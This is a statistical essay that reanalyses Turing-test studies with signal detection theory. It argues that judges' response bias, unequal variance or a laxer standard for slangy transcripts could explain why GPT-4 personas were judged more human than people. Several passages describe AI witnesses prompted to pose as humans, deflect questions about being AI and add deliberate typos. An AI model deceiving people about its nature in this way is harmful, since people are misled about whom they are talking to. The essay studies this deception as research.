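GPT-3.5 was probably worse. Its overall accuracy was 31.4%, which on an even mix of people and AIs means that it judged the AIs human 37 percentage points more often than the people. A gap of that size gives a d' closest to zero when the two rates are equally far from 50%, here 31.4% for people and 68.6% for AIs. So GPT-3.5's d' was −0.97 or lower, whatever its bias. By the same reasoning, the original interactive judges, who were right about 64.8% of these transcripts, had a d' of at least +0.76.

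### What accuracy hid in the replication

In the replication, GPT-4o was right about 49% of the transcripts and the students who read them about 60%. Rathi and colleagues note GPT-4o's strong bias toward "human" verdicts, but they also conclude that it is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. The rates for all ten AI witnesses together don't support that conclusion:

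| Judges | Right about people | Right about AIs | Right overall | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive students | 71% | 60% | 64% | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Displaced students | 73% | 53% | 60% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 25% | 49% | 0.73 | −1.04 |

GPT-4o's accuracy was below 50%, but its d' is clearly positive and slightly higher than that of the students who read the same transcripts. The difference of 0.04 could come from rounding in the published percentages. GPT-4o stands out for its bias.

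If GPT-4o kept its d' of 0.73 but had the displaced students' c of −0.27, it would judge about 74% of the people and 46% of the AIs to be human, and be right about 61% of the time. Changing only the criterion would remove the whole 11-point gap in accuracy.

Bias lowers GPT-4o's accuracy so much because the replication had more AIs than people. A judge who always answered "AI" would have been right 64% of the time, as often as the interactive judges. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of AIs identified with the share of "AI" verdicts that are correct. The interactive judges scored 0.69, the displaced students 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.39. But always answering "AI" would have scored 0.78, so F1 also depends on bias.

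Measures of agreement also depend on how often each judge answers "human". GPT-4o's verdicts agreed only modestly with those of the interactive judges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Rathi and colleagues treat this as a sign that GPT-4o judges differently from people. However, GPT-4o answered "human" for 81% of the transcripts and the interactive judges for about 51%, so they had to disagree on at least 30% of them. Even if they had ranked every witness in the same order, kappa could not have been higher than about 0.39.

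GPT-4o and the students may not have been equally sensitive, because the ten AI witnesses differed greatly and ELIZA was by far the easiest to catch. GPT-4o caught ELIZA 84% of the time but only 25% of the AIs overall, so ELIZA must account for a large part of its successes. The software chose ELIZA and three other witnesses more often than the rest. If ELIZA played a fifth of the AI games, GPT-4o's d' against the other nine witnesses, all versions of GPT-4o, would be only about 0.14, compared with 0.47 for the displaced students.

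So GPT-4o's low accuracy is not evidence of low sensitivity, but the students may still have been better than GPT-4o at distinguishing people from language models. Finding out would require the pass rate for each witness, or GPT-4o's confidence ratings.

### The same judges, a different c

When only the AI witness changes, c changes sign for the students who read the transcripts, as it does for the 2023 interactive judges, but the change is larger for the students. Comparing people with Dragon gives a c of −0.49, which looks like a considerable lean toward "human". Comparing people with ELIZA, which the students judged human 15% of the time, gives a c of +0.41, which looks like almost as large a lean toward "AI".

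Rearranging the two definitions shows how much of c comes from the choice of AI. Since z(F) = z(H) − d', the formula for c becomes

c = −z(H) + d' ÷ 2

The term −z(H) depends only on how often the judges call humans human, so for these students it is −0.21 whichever AI they are judging. The other term, d'/2, changes with the AI. For Dragon, d' is −0.57, so this term is −0.28 and c is −0.49. For ELIZA, d' is +1.24, so the term is +0.62 and c is +0.41.

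The replication has more witnesses to compare. The displaced students passed 73% of the people throughout:

| AI witness | Pass rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIKTOK persona | 84% | −0.38 | −0.80 |
| SARDONIC persona | 64% | +0.25 | −0.49 |
| MINIMAL prompt | 30% | +1.14 | −0.04 |
| ELIZA | 12% | +1.79 | +0.28 |

These students' bias ranges from a strong lean toward "human" to a lean toward "AI", depending on the row. The more convincing the AI, the more they seem to lean toward "human".

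This makes c a poor explanation for an AI's success. When an AI passes more often than people, d' is negative, and half of it enters c as an apparent lean toward "human". This term accounts for more than half of the students' c of −0.49 against Dragon. Using that c to explain Dragon's success is therefore partly circular.

Jones and Bergen describe their 2023 judges as generally biased toward "AI" verdicts, perhaps because the judges hated the idea of being fooled or assumed that few people were online. That fits the judges' c of +0.18 against ELIZA but not their c of −0.20 against Dragon.

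Comparing two judges is safer if they read the same transcripts, but c can mislead even then. With Dragon as the AI witness, GPT-4's c is −0.08, close to neutral, and the students' is −0.49, yet GPT-4 judged 65% of the real people to be AIs. Its −z(H) is +0.39, so its criterion was well above its average impression of a person, and c is near zero only because d' is large and negative. The students' criterion was 0.21 below their average impression of a person. These distances don't depend on the choice of AI witness, but they don't show why a judge takes people for AIs, which may be because its criterion is strict or because its impressions of people are low.

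## Can a lean toward answering "human" put GPT-4 above real people?

In the standard signal detection model, a lean toward answering "human" raises the pass rates of both people and AIs. If people seem more human on average, no lean, however strong, can put GPT-4 above them. The exception is when people vary much more than GPT-4 in how human they seem, in which case a very strong lean can put GPT-4 ahead even though the average person seems more human.

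### Why judges might lean toward "human"

A judge who expects mostly people, or who would hate to insult one, has reason to lean toward "human". Signal detection theory specifies how far. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the general formula. With "human" as the yes answer, it becomes:

best β = [P(AI) ÷ P(human)] × [(value of catching an AI + cost of passing one) ÷ (value of recognising a person + cost of failing one)]

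P(AI) and P(human) are the shares of AIs and people among the witnesses. As before, β is the height of the human curve at the criterion divided by the height of the AI curve there. The judge should answer "human" whenever a person is at least β times as likely as an AI to give that impression.

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, also give the relation between β and the position of the criterion, which leads to:

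best c = ln(best β) ÷ d'

Suppose three in four witnesses are people and the judge only wants to be right as often as possible. The best β is 1/3, so the judge should answer "human" unless the impression is more than three times as typical of an AI as of a person. With a d' of 1, that means a c of −1.1, and the judge would pass 95% of the people and 73% of the AIs. A judge who expects equal numbers, but thinks that failing a person is three times as bad as passing an AI, should use the same criterion.

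A less sensitive judge should lean more strongly toward answering "human", because someone who learns little from the conversation should rely more on what they knew beforehand. With the same witnesses and a d' of 0.5, the best c is −2.2, and the judge would call 99% of the people and 97% of the AIs human.

The formula applies only when d' is positive. If an AI seems more human than people do, seeming human is evidence of being an AI. A judge who still answers "human" whenever a witness seems human enough then does best by setting the threshold so that every witness gets the same answer.

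In the 2025 replication, 64% of the transcripts had AI witnesses, so the actual mix of witnesses can't explain the lean toward "human". The students who read the transcripts had a d' of 0.69 over all the AIs, so their most accurate criterion would have been a c of +0.84, a strong lean toward "AI". Their c was −0.27, which would have been best if 55% of the witnesses had been people. GPT-4o's c of −1.04 would have been best if 68% had been people. A fairly modest error about the mix would therefore be enough to produce either lean.

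Judges may also presume that others are human without estimating what proportion are. Yan and colleagues compare this with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Similarly, someone who gets fluent, relevant replies in a chat may assume that a person is writing them. This presumption should be weaker in a Turing test, where judges know that some witnesses are AIs.

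### How readily do judges move their criterion?

People usually move their criterion too little when experimenters give them a reason to move it. *Not All People Are Cut Out for Strategic Criterion Shifting* (Miller and Kantner, 2020) describes a memory experiment in which the share of old items alternated between 30% and 70%, with the knowledge of the 95 participants. Some people moved their criterion a long way and others didn't move it at all. Only one person reached the best criterion in both conditions of a task. People who shifted a lot when tested on words also tended to shift a lot on faces (a correlation of 0.58).

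Not shifting can greatly reduce accuracy. One participant who stayed strict throughout made many more errors than another who had a much worse memory but adjusted almost perfectly. Miller and Kantner found no sign that intelligence or working memory explains why some people shift more than others, and they suggest that willingness may explain it.

Another experiment they describe resembles the situation of a judge who can't tell people from AIs. Participants had to identify suspects they had never seen, supposedly because a malfunction had prevented the study phase. They had strong instructions to avoid false alarms in one condition and misses in the other. With no memories to use, the sensible policy was to give the same answer every time within each condition. A few people did roughly that, but many hardly changed their criterion between conditions.

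Payoffs don't explain the lean any better. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, note that people don't easily adapt their criteria to the payoffs experimenters set. People also bring their own expectations, which produce biases even when neither the proportions nor the payoffs favour one answer. A lean toward "human" among students earning course credit therefore needn't reflect any calculation about the experiment.

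Language models are less consistent. Laubrock told six open-weight models and their post-trained versions what share of a set of German texts was AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, while sensitivity stayed roughly the same. This change raises the odds that a text is AI-written 16-fold, so an ideal judge would raise its own odds by the same factor. The base models changed theirs by less, and most of the post-trained models by more.

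### Judges who didn't know that AIs were present

Yan and colleagues' experiment is well suited to testing for a presumption of humanness, because the 786 participants weren't told that some of their teammates might be AIs. They worked in groups of three that included zero, one or two AIs, and every member had a neutral pseudonym. Each group had ten minutes to rank items for surviving a plane crash, settle a dilemma about a self-driving car or invent a film plot.

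The AIs followed prompts to write short, casual messages with occasional spelling mistakes and to deflect if anybody asked whether they were an AI. Some were supportive and others argumentative. The software checked the chat about every 25 seconds and gave each AI a 50% chance of posting. Participants learned only after the discussion that they had to judge whether each teammate was human.

Their overall d' was 0.117 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.257), and d' was not clearly different from zero in any of the three tasks. It was also not clearly different from zero in the groups with two people and one AI, where it was 0.017 for argumentative AIs and −0.068 for supportive ones.

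Yan and colleagues conclude that participants were uniformly poor at telling humans from AI. The evidence for this is weak, because each person judged only two teammates, which is far too few to estimate an individual's sensitivity, and in many groups the two were both human or both AI.

The conversations contained plenty of information for telling the AIs from the people. In 149 groups with two people and one AI, a statistical classifier using features such as word choice, emotional tone and response times achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.983, equivalent to a d' of about 3. When it had to pick the AI in each group, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Removing the response times made almost no difference. The AIs used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone than the people.

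The comparison is unfair because the classifier learned from labelled examples, which the participants never had. But it shows that the low d' was not due to a lack of clues. Participants explained their verdicts by citing speed, fluency and scripted-sounding messages, but these impressions had little to do with who was an AI.

About 56% of the teammates were people. For judges with so little sensitivity, the formula gives a best c of −2.2, which in practice means answering "human" every time. Participants were right in 54% of the 1,315 definite verdicts and would have been right in 56% if they had always answered "human", so a stronger lean would have made them slightly more accurate.

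### Why β makes the lean look slight

The paper's β of 1.065 makes the lean look slight, but β is bound to be close to 1 when sensitivity is this low. The reason lies in the heights of the two curves, centred at +d'/2 and −d'/2, at the criterion c:

β = exp(−(c − d'/2)² ÷ 2) ÷ exp(−(c + d'/2)² ÷ 2) = exp(d' × c)

The squared terms cancel, leaving only the product of d' and c. In Yan and colleagues' convention, with "AI" as the yes answer, β is exp(0.117 × 0.54) = 1.065, the published value. With "human" as the yes answer, c is −0.54 and β is 0.94, the reciprocal.

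When d' is zero, β is exactly 1 whether a judge labels 5% or 95% of the witnesses as human. If participants had kept their d' of 0.117 but had a c of −2, they would have labelled only 2% or 3% of their teammates as AI, yet β would still have been 0.79. With a d' of 2, their actual c of −0.54 would have given a β of 0.34.

β isn't wrong here, but it measures something else. It gives the strength of the evidence at the criterion, and when the two curves nearly coincide, almost every impression is weak evidence. How often participants prefer one answer to the other is a separate matter, and c is the better guide to it.

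The paper describes leaving "Not sure" answers out of its rates, but the published rates (217 of 685 and 245 of 887) include them in the totals. The table shows c and β calculated each way, with "human" as the yes answer.

| "Not sure" answers | People passing | AIs passing | d' | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as passes | 72% | 68% | 0.12 | −0.54 | 0.94 |
| Left out | 67% | 62% | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.95 |
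| Counted as fails | 56% | 52% | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.99 |

The lean is toward "human" in every row, and its size varies fivefold while β barely changes. People also pass slightly more often than the AIs in every row, even when judges had no warning that AIs were present.

### Why a lean alone cannot reverse the order

This follows from the formula for the ROC curve:

H = Φ(z(F) + d')

Φ is an increasing function and Φ(z(F)) equals F, so H is greater than F if d' is positive, equal to F if d' is zero, and less than F if d' is negative. The criterion affects how large both rates are, but not which is larger.

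Take the interactive judges of 2023, whose d' for people against Dragon was 0.42, and move their criterion:

| c | People passing | Dragon passing | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 21% | 11% | 10 points |
| 0 | 58% | 42% | 17 points |
| −1 | 89% | 79% | 10 points |
| −2 | 99% | 96% | 2 points |

As the judges become more lax, the lead shrinks toward zero but never changes sign.

The result holds for curves of any shape, as long as the human curve is the AI curve moved to the right, because more of the human curve then lies above any criterion. Judges can also have different criteria, or change theirs between transcripts, provided that the criterion doesn't depend on whether the witness is a person or an AI. People would then be judged human more often than the AI at each criterion, and therefore on average. Random assignment of transcripts matters because the AI could be judged human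 more often than people if most of its transcripts went to the judges most inclined to answer "human".

Careless answers can't reverse the order either. If some students click "human" without reading, they add the same amount to both pass rates and shrink any difference the other students produce. Laubrock makes the same general point about language models, that a response bias shifts the preference for all texts alike and so can't make human texts seem more AI-like than AI texts.

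A simple lean toward answering "human" can't explain the change in pass rates between the interactive judges of 2023 and the students in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*. Dragon's pass rate rose from 49.7% to 78%. If the students had differed only in being more lax, the pass rate for people would have risen from 66% to 88%, but it fell to 58.2%. A laxer criterion can't raise one pass rate and lower the other, so the students' impressions of the witnesses must have differed too, or their criterion must have depended on the witness.

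On the equal-width model, the leans in these tests actually made the persona's lead smaller. When d' is negative, the gap in the AI's favour is widest at a c of zero and shrinks as the judge leans either way:

| Judges | Persona's lead | Lead with no lean (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2023 transcripts | 20 points | 22 points |
| GPT-4, 2023 transcripts | 36 points | 36 points |
| Students, 2025 transcripts | 11 points | 15 points |
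| GPT-4o, 2025 transcripts | 3 points | 10 points |

GPT-4o answered "human" for nearly everybody, which left little room for a difference between the persona and real people. If it had the same d' but no lean toward answering "human", the persona's lead would have been about three times as large.

### What if people vary more than the AI?

All of this assumes that the two curves are equally wide, which is doubtful because the human curve covers a varied group of people and the AI's covers a single persona. If people vary more, their curve extends further in both directions, and a larger share of it than of the AI's can fall below a lax criterion.

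Put the AI's average humanness at 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Let the human average be m, the human standard deviation s and the criterion k, all on the same scale. Then

H = Φ((m − k) ÷ s) and F = Φ(−k)

When s is greater than 1, the AI passes more often than people if k is below −m ÷ (s − 1).

For example, suppose that the human average is 0.3 and the human standard deviation is 2. The average person seems more human than the average AI conversation, and a randomly chosen person would seem more human than a randomly chosen AI about 55% of the time. But the pass rates cross over when the criterion is at −0.3:

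| Criterion (k) | People passing | AI passing |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 36% | 16% |
| 0 | 56% | 50% |
| −0.3 | 62% | 62% |
| −1 | 74% | 84% |
| −2 | 87% | 98% |

With a criterion of −1, the rates are 74% and 84%, almost the same as the 73% and 84% that Rathi and colleagues found in the replication. The usual formulas give a d' of −0.35 and a c of −0.83, also close to the replication's −0.38 and −0.80. Somebody who saw only these verdicts would wrongly conclude that the AI seemed more human on average.

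In this case, the lean does affect who ranks higher. If the judges became stricter by moving their criterion from −1 to 0, people would go from ten points behind GPT-4 to six points ahead.

### How much more variable would people have to be?

The pass rates give a minimum. The average person is z(H) human standard deviations above the criterion, and the average AI conversation is z(F) AI standard deviations above it. For the human average to be at least as high as the AI's, the human standard deviation times z(H) must be at least the AI's times z(F). When both pass rates are above 50%, this means

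human SD ÷ AI SD ≥ z(F) ÷ z(H)

For the students who read the 2023 transcripts, the minimum is 0.772 ÷ 0.207, or 3.7. The table gives this minimum for each test in which the persona was judged human more often than real people were. It also gives what the difference between the human and AI averages would be, in AI standard deviations, if people were 1.3 times as variable as the AI.

| Judges | z(H) | z(F) | Minimum ratio | People's average minus the AI's, at a ratio of 1.3 |
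|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive students, 2025 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.3 | −0.02 |
| Students, 2023 transcripts | 0.21 | 0.77 | 3.7 | −0.50 |
| Students, 2025 transcripts | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.6 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 transcripts | 1.41 | 1.64 | 1.2 | +0.18 |
| GPT-4, 2023 transcripts | −0.39 | 0.55 | None | −1.06 |

No ratio of widths can explain the results with GPT-4 as the judge. It judged fewer than half of the people and more than half of the Dragon witnesses to be human, so the average person was below its criterion and the average Dragon conversation was above it. Widening a bell curve doesn't move its centre across the criterion.

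The figure of 1.3 comes from recognition memory, where researchers have measured the widths many times. Miller and Wolford (1999), in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*, found an ROC slope of 0.76 in z units and cite earlier experiments with an average slope of 0.78. These slopes mean that old items vary about 1.3 times as much as new ones. The direction is fairly consistent across memory experiments, but Chen, Heathcote and colleagues (2023), in *Greater target or lure variability?*, mention a short-term memory task and an eyewitness task in which the new items varied more.

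A ratio of 1.3 would be enough to explain GPT-4o's verdicts, and just about enough to explain those of the interactive students of 2025. It would not explain the verdicts of the students who read transcripts in either experiment. The minimum of 3.7 is imprecise because 58.2% is close to 50%, which makes z(H) small. If the true pass rates were 62% and 74%, the minimum would be 2.1, still well above 1.3.

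Human-or-AI judgements needn't have the same ratio as memory judgements, and psychologists disagree about what causes the difference in memory. One proposed cause is that people learn some items better than others. Spanton and Berry (2020), in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, tested this idea in three experiments and found no support for it. Spanton and Berry (2022), in *Does variability in recognition memory scale with mean memory strength*, found that the variability of old items grew with their average strength. If something similar held for humanness, people and a persona with about the same average would also have about the same spread, and the exception wouldn't apply.

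Disagreement between readers makes large ratios harder to reach. Each curve's width reflects differences between readers as well as between witnesses, so if readers disagree equally about people and AIs, their disagreement brings the two widths closer together. Agreement among the replication's readers was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54). If half of the AI curve's variance came from the readers, the human witnesses themselves would have to vary 2.1 times as much as the AI's conversations to give a total ratio of 1.6, and 5.2 times as much to give 3.7.

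The human curve might also be skewed. If a few human witnesses are so stiff or uncooperative that almost no judge thinks they are human, they lower the human pass rate however lax the judges are. If 13% of the human witnesses in the replication were like this, the rest would match the persona's 84% pass rate. The share would have to be 25% for the students who read the 2023 transcripts, and 51% with GPT-4 as the judge. Some of the 2023 witnesses did pretend to be bots, but 25% would be a large share.

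Yan and colleagues provide some direct evidence about the widths. They asked participants to rate each teammate's humanness from 1 to 7, and people averaged 5.40 and the AIs 5.10. The published confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.56 for people and 1.78 for the AIs, so ratings varied slightly less for people, the opposite of what the exception requires. Mixing supportive and argumentative AIs can't explain the AIs' wider spread, because the two styles received almost the same humanness ratings. A seven-point scale compresses high ratings, which may have reduced the spread for people more than for the AIs, and the AIs were not following the TIKTOK prompt. Still, these ratings give no sign that people vary 1.6 times as much as an AI, let alone 3.7 times.

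## Could judges have applied a laxer standard to GPT-4 than to people?

If people seem more human than GPT-4, a bias toward answering "human" that applies equally to every witness can't make GPT-4 pass more often than people, at least when the two curves are about equally wide. But if something in GPT-4's writing leads judges to apply a laxer standard to its transcripts, it could pass more often even though people seem more human.

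Judges don't know which witnesses are AIs, so they could only apply a laxer standard to GPT-4 in response to something in the transcript. Slang is the obvious candidate, since the persona prompt called for it and the students in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* often gave an informal tone as their reason for answering "human". A student who didn't want to call a chatty teenager a bot might have needed less evidence than usual to answer "human".

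### How much lower would the bar have to be?

Give people and GPT-4 separate criteria, k_H and k_A, and write m_H and m_A for how human each seems on average. With equally wide curves,

z(H) = m_H − k_H and z(F) = m_A − k_A

and so

measured d' = (m_H − m_A) − (k_H − k_A)

Measured d' is therefore the real difference in apparent humanness between people and GPT-4, minus the amount by which the judge lowers the criterion for GPT-4 (k_H − k_A). This amount is zero if the judge applies the same criterion to both, and d' then measures the real difference. But if the judge applies a lower criterion to GPT-4, d' can be negative even if GPT-4 did not seem more human than people did.

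For the students who read the 2023 transcripts, the measured d' was −0.57. If people and Dragon seemed equally human to them, the students must have set their threshold for answering "human" 0.57 standard deviations lower for Dragon than for people. If people seemed more human by 0.42, as they did to the interactive judges, the threshold must have been 0.99 lower for Dragon. Compared with the interactive judges, the students would then have set it about 0.2 higher for people and about 0.8 lower for Dragon.

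Some people also use slang and would benefit from the same leniency. Suppose that 90% of Dragon's transcripts and 30% of the human ones are slangy, and that nothing else affects the verdicts. The students would then have to pass about 81% of the slangy transcripts and 48% of the others in order to pass 78% of Dragon's transcripts and 58.2% of the human ones. That is a difference of 0.93 standard deviations, and it would have to be larger if more people used slang.

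### The same dispute in memory research

Psychologists have argued about a very similar result since the 1990s. In 1995, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived a procedure in which people hear lists of words related to a theme word that is left out. For example, a list might include "bed", "rest", "awake" and "tired", but not "sleep". On a later test, people often say that they heard the theme word. *The Case Against a Criterion-Shift Account of False Memory* (Wixted and Stretch, 2000) describes one experiment in which people called the missing theme words "old", meaning previously heard, 72% of the time, but did so only 65% of the time for words they had heard.

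Miller and Wolford noticed that this comparison involves two different kinds of word. A theme word is related to every word on its list, and nobody had checked how often people would call it "old" after hearing it. They repeated the experiment with 24 students, adding some lists that included the theme word and others of unrelated words.

| Kind of word | Called "old" when studied | Called "old" when not studied | Sensitivity | Bias |
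|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme words | 97% | 81% | 1.37 | −1.19 |
| Related words | 88% | 36% | 1.63 | −0.35 |
| Unrelated words | 60% | 11% | 1.34 | +0.42 |

The last two columns are versions of d' and c that allow for curves of unequal width. Sensitivity was similar for all three kinds of word, but bias differed by 1.6 standard deviations between theme words and unrelated words. Miller and Wolford concluded that most of the false memories came from a laxer criterion for theme words. A second experiment, with 19 students and confidence ratings, found the same bias for theme words and a similar bias for related words (−0.41). The bias for unrelated words was close to zero in that experiment.

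They also suggested that this could happen because participants realise that most lists have a theme. When a test word fits a theme they remember, they would assume that it was probably on the list and accept a weaker memory of it. The stronger bias account of GPT-4's lead is the same explanation with "uses slang" in place of "fits a theme".

### Why measured bias can't settle it

A reviewer of Miller and Wolford's paper suggested another explanation, that hearing a list of words related to "sleep" might strengthen the memory of "sleep" itself, whether or not it was on the list. The curves for studied and unstudied theme words would then both lie further up the scale, and people could be using the same criterion for every word.

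Wixted and Stretch argue that this was what Roediger and McDermott meant, and they show with simple numbers that it predicts the same bias values. In their Model 1, being on the list adds 1 unit to a word's strength. Association with the other words adds 2 units for theme words, 1 for related words and none for unrelated words. The criterion is 1.5 for every word.

In Model 3, which represents Miller and Wolford's account, association adds nothing. Every studied word has a strength of 1 and every unstudied word a strength of 0, but people use a criterion of −0.5 for theme words, 0.5 for related words and 1.5 for unrelated words. (Model 2, in which theme words gain nothing from being studied, was one that nobody had proposed, according to Wixted and Stretch.)

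| | Theme words | Related words | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: strength if studied, if not | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Model 1: criterion | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Model 3: strength if studied, if not | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Model 3: criterion | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both models: "old" if studied | 93% | 69% | 31% |
| Both models: "old" if not studied | 69% | 31% | 7% |
| Both models: d' | 1 | 1 | 1 |
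| Both models: c | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The percentages are calculated from the strengths, using a standard deviation of 1. In both models, people call an unstudied theme word "old" exactly as often as a related word they did study. The models differ in whether people remember the theme word too well or are too lenient with it. The responses are identical because moving both curves up the scale has the same effect as moving the criterion down.

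Wixted and Stretch point out that both models assume equal sensitivity for the three kinds of word, so finding it favours neither. Miller and Wolford had objected that it would be a coincidence if the curves had shifted. Wixted and Stretch also calculate that if people had called only 81% of the studied theme words "old", the same as the unstudied ones, sensitivity would have been zero but the bias value would still have been −0.76. Miller and Wolford could therefore have read the bias values as support for a laxer criterion however the experiment had turned out.

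Miller and Wolford's best independent evidence came from recall. Participants wrongly recalled missing theme words 68% of the time before they had heard any list that included its theme word, and 32% of the time afterwards. Miller and Wolford thought people had learned how strong a memory of a real theme word is and raised their standard. Wixted and Stretch reply that finding a theme word on a list should make people more willing to believe that other lists included theirs, which is the opposite of what happened. They also note that Miller and Wolford did not test whether the drop was statistically significant.

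### Do people change their standard from one item to the next?

Since the bias values fit both accounts, researchers looked for other ways to tell them apart. If people call theme words "old" because they have chosen a low standard, a warning should make them raise it. Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *False alarms about false memories*, report that false recognition stays high even when participants know about the effect and are told to be very strict. They also report that some changes to the experiment raise true recognition while lowering false recognition, or the reverse, which a change of standard alone can't easily explain. Gallo, Roediger and McDermott (2001), in *Associative false recognition occurs without strategic criterion shifts*, compared unwarned people with three groups told to avoid the false memories, and concluded that this kind of false recognition occurs without people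 strategically changing their standard.

People also often report remembering details of hearing the theme word, which someone who was guessing from the theme shouldn't do. Miller and Wolford's participants said they remembered 44% of the unstudied theme words, compared with 80% of the studied ones. Miller and Wolford weren't persuaded by such reports, because people may also apply a criterion when deciding whether to say "I remember it", and that criterion could be lower for theme words too.

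Another objection is that resetting a criterion for every item takes effort. Miller and Wolford's test mixed 72 words, and Wixted and Stretch estimate that participants would have had to change their criterion more than 40 times in a few minutes. They doubt that people do this, because participants in two experiments didn't change their criterion between items even when it was easy to do so. In those experiments, half the words on each list were red and appeared five times, and the other half were blue and appeared once. The test mixed them with new red and blue words. Participants should have remembered the studied red words well, so it made sense to require a stronger memory before calling a red word "old". Participants who did so would have made fewer false alarms to new red words than to new blue ones.

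People didn't use a stricter criterion for red words than for blue ones, although every participant knew that the red words had appeared more often. The false-alarm rates were 20% for red and 18% for blue in one experiment, and 13% and 15% in the other. When the strong and weak words were on separate lists, people did use a stricter criterion after the strong list, so they understood the principle but seemed unwilling to apply it word by word. Measured bias still differed between the colours (c was −0.03 for red and 0.36 for blue in the first experiment), even though there was no sign in the false-alarm rates that the criterion had moved.

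Later work mostly supports this. Starns, Hicks and Marsh, in *Repetition effects in associative false recognition*, ran three experiments on why studying a list several times reduces false memories, and describe criterion shifts based on a list's theme as "the exception, not the rule". However, *Strategic responding in false recognition tasks* found in two experiments that people sometimes answered according to how well a word fitted a theme when they believed this would help. Gallo et al. (2004), in *Monitoring false recognition with criterial recollection*, list theoretical and empirical objections to Miller and Wolford's account but still consider criterion shifts a critical concern. The dispute now extends to emotional words, for which Cooper, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating a bias account of emotional false memories*, tried both a warning about the criterion and a forced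 choice.

This evidence makes a separate standard for slangy transcripts only slightly less likely. Someone recognising words makes a decision every few seconds, whereas a student reading a transcript has time to form an opinion of the witness and decide how much benefit of the doubt to give. The argument from effort doesn't apply to language models. GPT-4 judged most of its transcripts one at a time, so it usually had no earlier standard to change.

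### An illusion that looks like a response bias

Something similar happens with visual illusions, which almost certainly change what people see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer if its tails point outward and shorter if they point inward. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) simulated ten observers who had to say whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). Perceived length varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observers answered "long" whenever it exceeded 6 cm. The tails changed only how long the lines looked, not the 6 cm criterion.

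In the paper's illustration, the tails make both lines look about 0.8 cm longer or shorter. The rates follow from the formulas:

| Tails | Long line called "long" | Short line called "long" | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Inward | 57% | 7% | 1.67 | +0.67 |

A change in appearance has shifted c by more than a standard deviation without changing d'. Witt and colleagues got similar values when they instead simulated a real response bias, in which the criterion moved but appearances stayed the same.

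Witt and colleagues wrote the paper because researchers often assume that d' reflects perception and c reflects decisions. For example, another group had studied two discs that move toward each other on a screen and can seem either to pass through each other or to bounce. Playing a sound as the discs meet makes people more likely to answer "bounce". The group found that the sound changed c but not d', and concluded that it affected people's decisions and not what they saw. Witt and colleagues reply that a sound that really made the discs look as if they bounced would have given the same result.

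The tails leave d' unchanged only because long and short lines have each kind equally often. Suppose the short lines all had outward tails, the long lines all had inward tails, and the illusion was 50% stronger, changing each line's apparent length by 1.2 cm. The short lines would look 6.2 cm long on average and the long lines 5.8 cm. Observers would call the short lines "long" 57% of the time and the long lines "long" 43% of the time, giving a d' of −0.33.

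The San Diego experiments are closer to this lopsided version, because only the AI was given the persona's style. Witt and colleagues also discuss designs like this, in which each kind of stimulus has its own manipulation. In these designs, d' changes both when the manipulation affects how the stimuli appear and when it affects how people decide, so a change in d' doesn't reveal which happened. The d' of −0.57 is therefore no better than c for determining whether Dragon's style made it seem more human or led the students to judge it more leniently.

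### "Slang lowers the bar" and "slang looks human"

For transcripts, the two accounts come down to the same inequality. Let x be how human a witness would seem without the slang, k the usual criterion and s the effect of slang. If slang makes a witness look more human, the judge answers "human" when

x + s > k

If slang lowers the bar, the judge answers "human" when

x > k − s

If slang makes a transcript seem more human, the verdict is the same as if slang led judges to lower their standard by an equal amount. Confidence ratings can't distinguish the two processes if slang moves every step of the scale by the same amount. Judges' stated reasons don't help either, because "they used slang" could describe either process.

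The two accounts may be the same if slang affects the judge only as evidence. A judge who thinks AIs rarely write "ngl" will consider a witness who writes it more likely to be a person. The judge could count the slang towards their impression of the witness or as a reason to require less from the rest of the conversation, but either way they'd be combining the same evidence.

The difference matters more if the judge has another motive. A judge might doubt that a slangy witness is human and still answer "human", because calling a real teenager a bot would be rude. Paying judges for correct answers should reduce this leniency, but it shouldn't help judges who believe that slang is a sign of a person. None of the San Diego experiments compared judges who were paid for correct answers with judges who weren't.

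### Style changed only for the AI

There is good evidence that the persona prompt matters. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat with a person and an AI at the same time and say which was human. The researchers gave GPT-4.5 either a persona or only a brief instruction to convince the judge that it was human. The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who never ended a sentence with a full stop, left out apostrophes and usually replied in fewer than five words. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with the persona and 36% without it. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1, the figures were 56% and 38%.

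Before that, Jones and Bergen had tried changing only the number of spelling and grammar mistakes they asked GPT-4 to make. With Dragon's prompt, it passed 50% of the time when asked for "some" errors and 35% when asked for "few", though the second figure comes from 57 games. More informality wasn't always better. Dragon's prompt was a lightly edited version of an earlier prompt, Sierra. The edit told the model to be less informal, and the pass rate rose from 39% to 50%.

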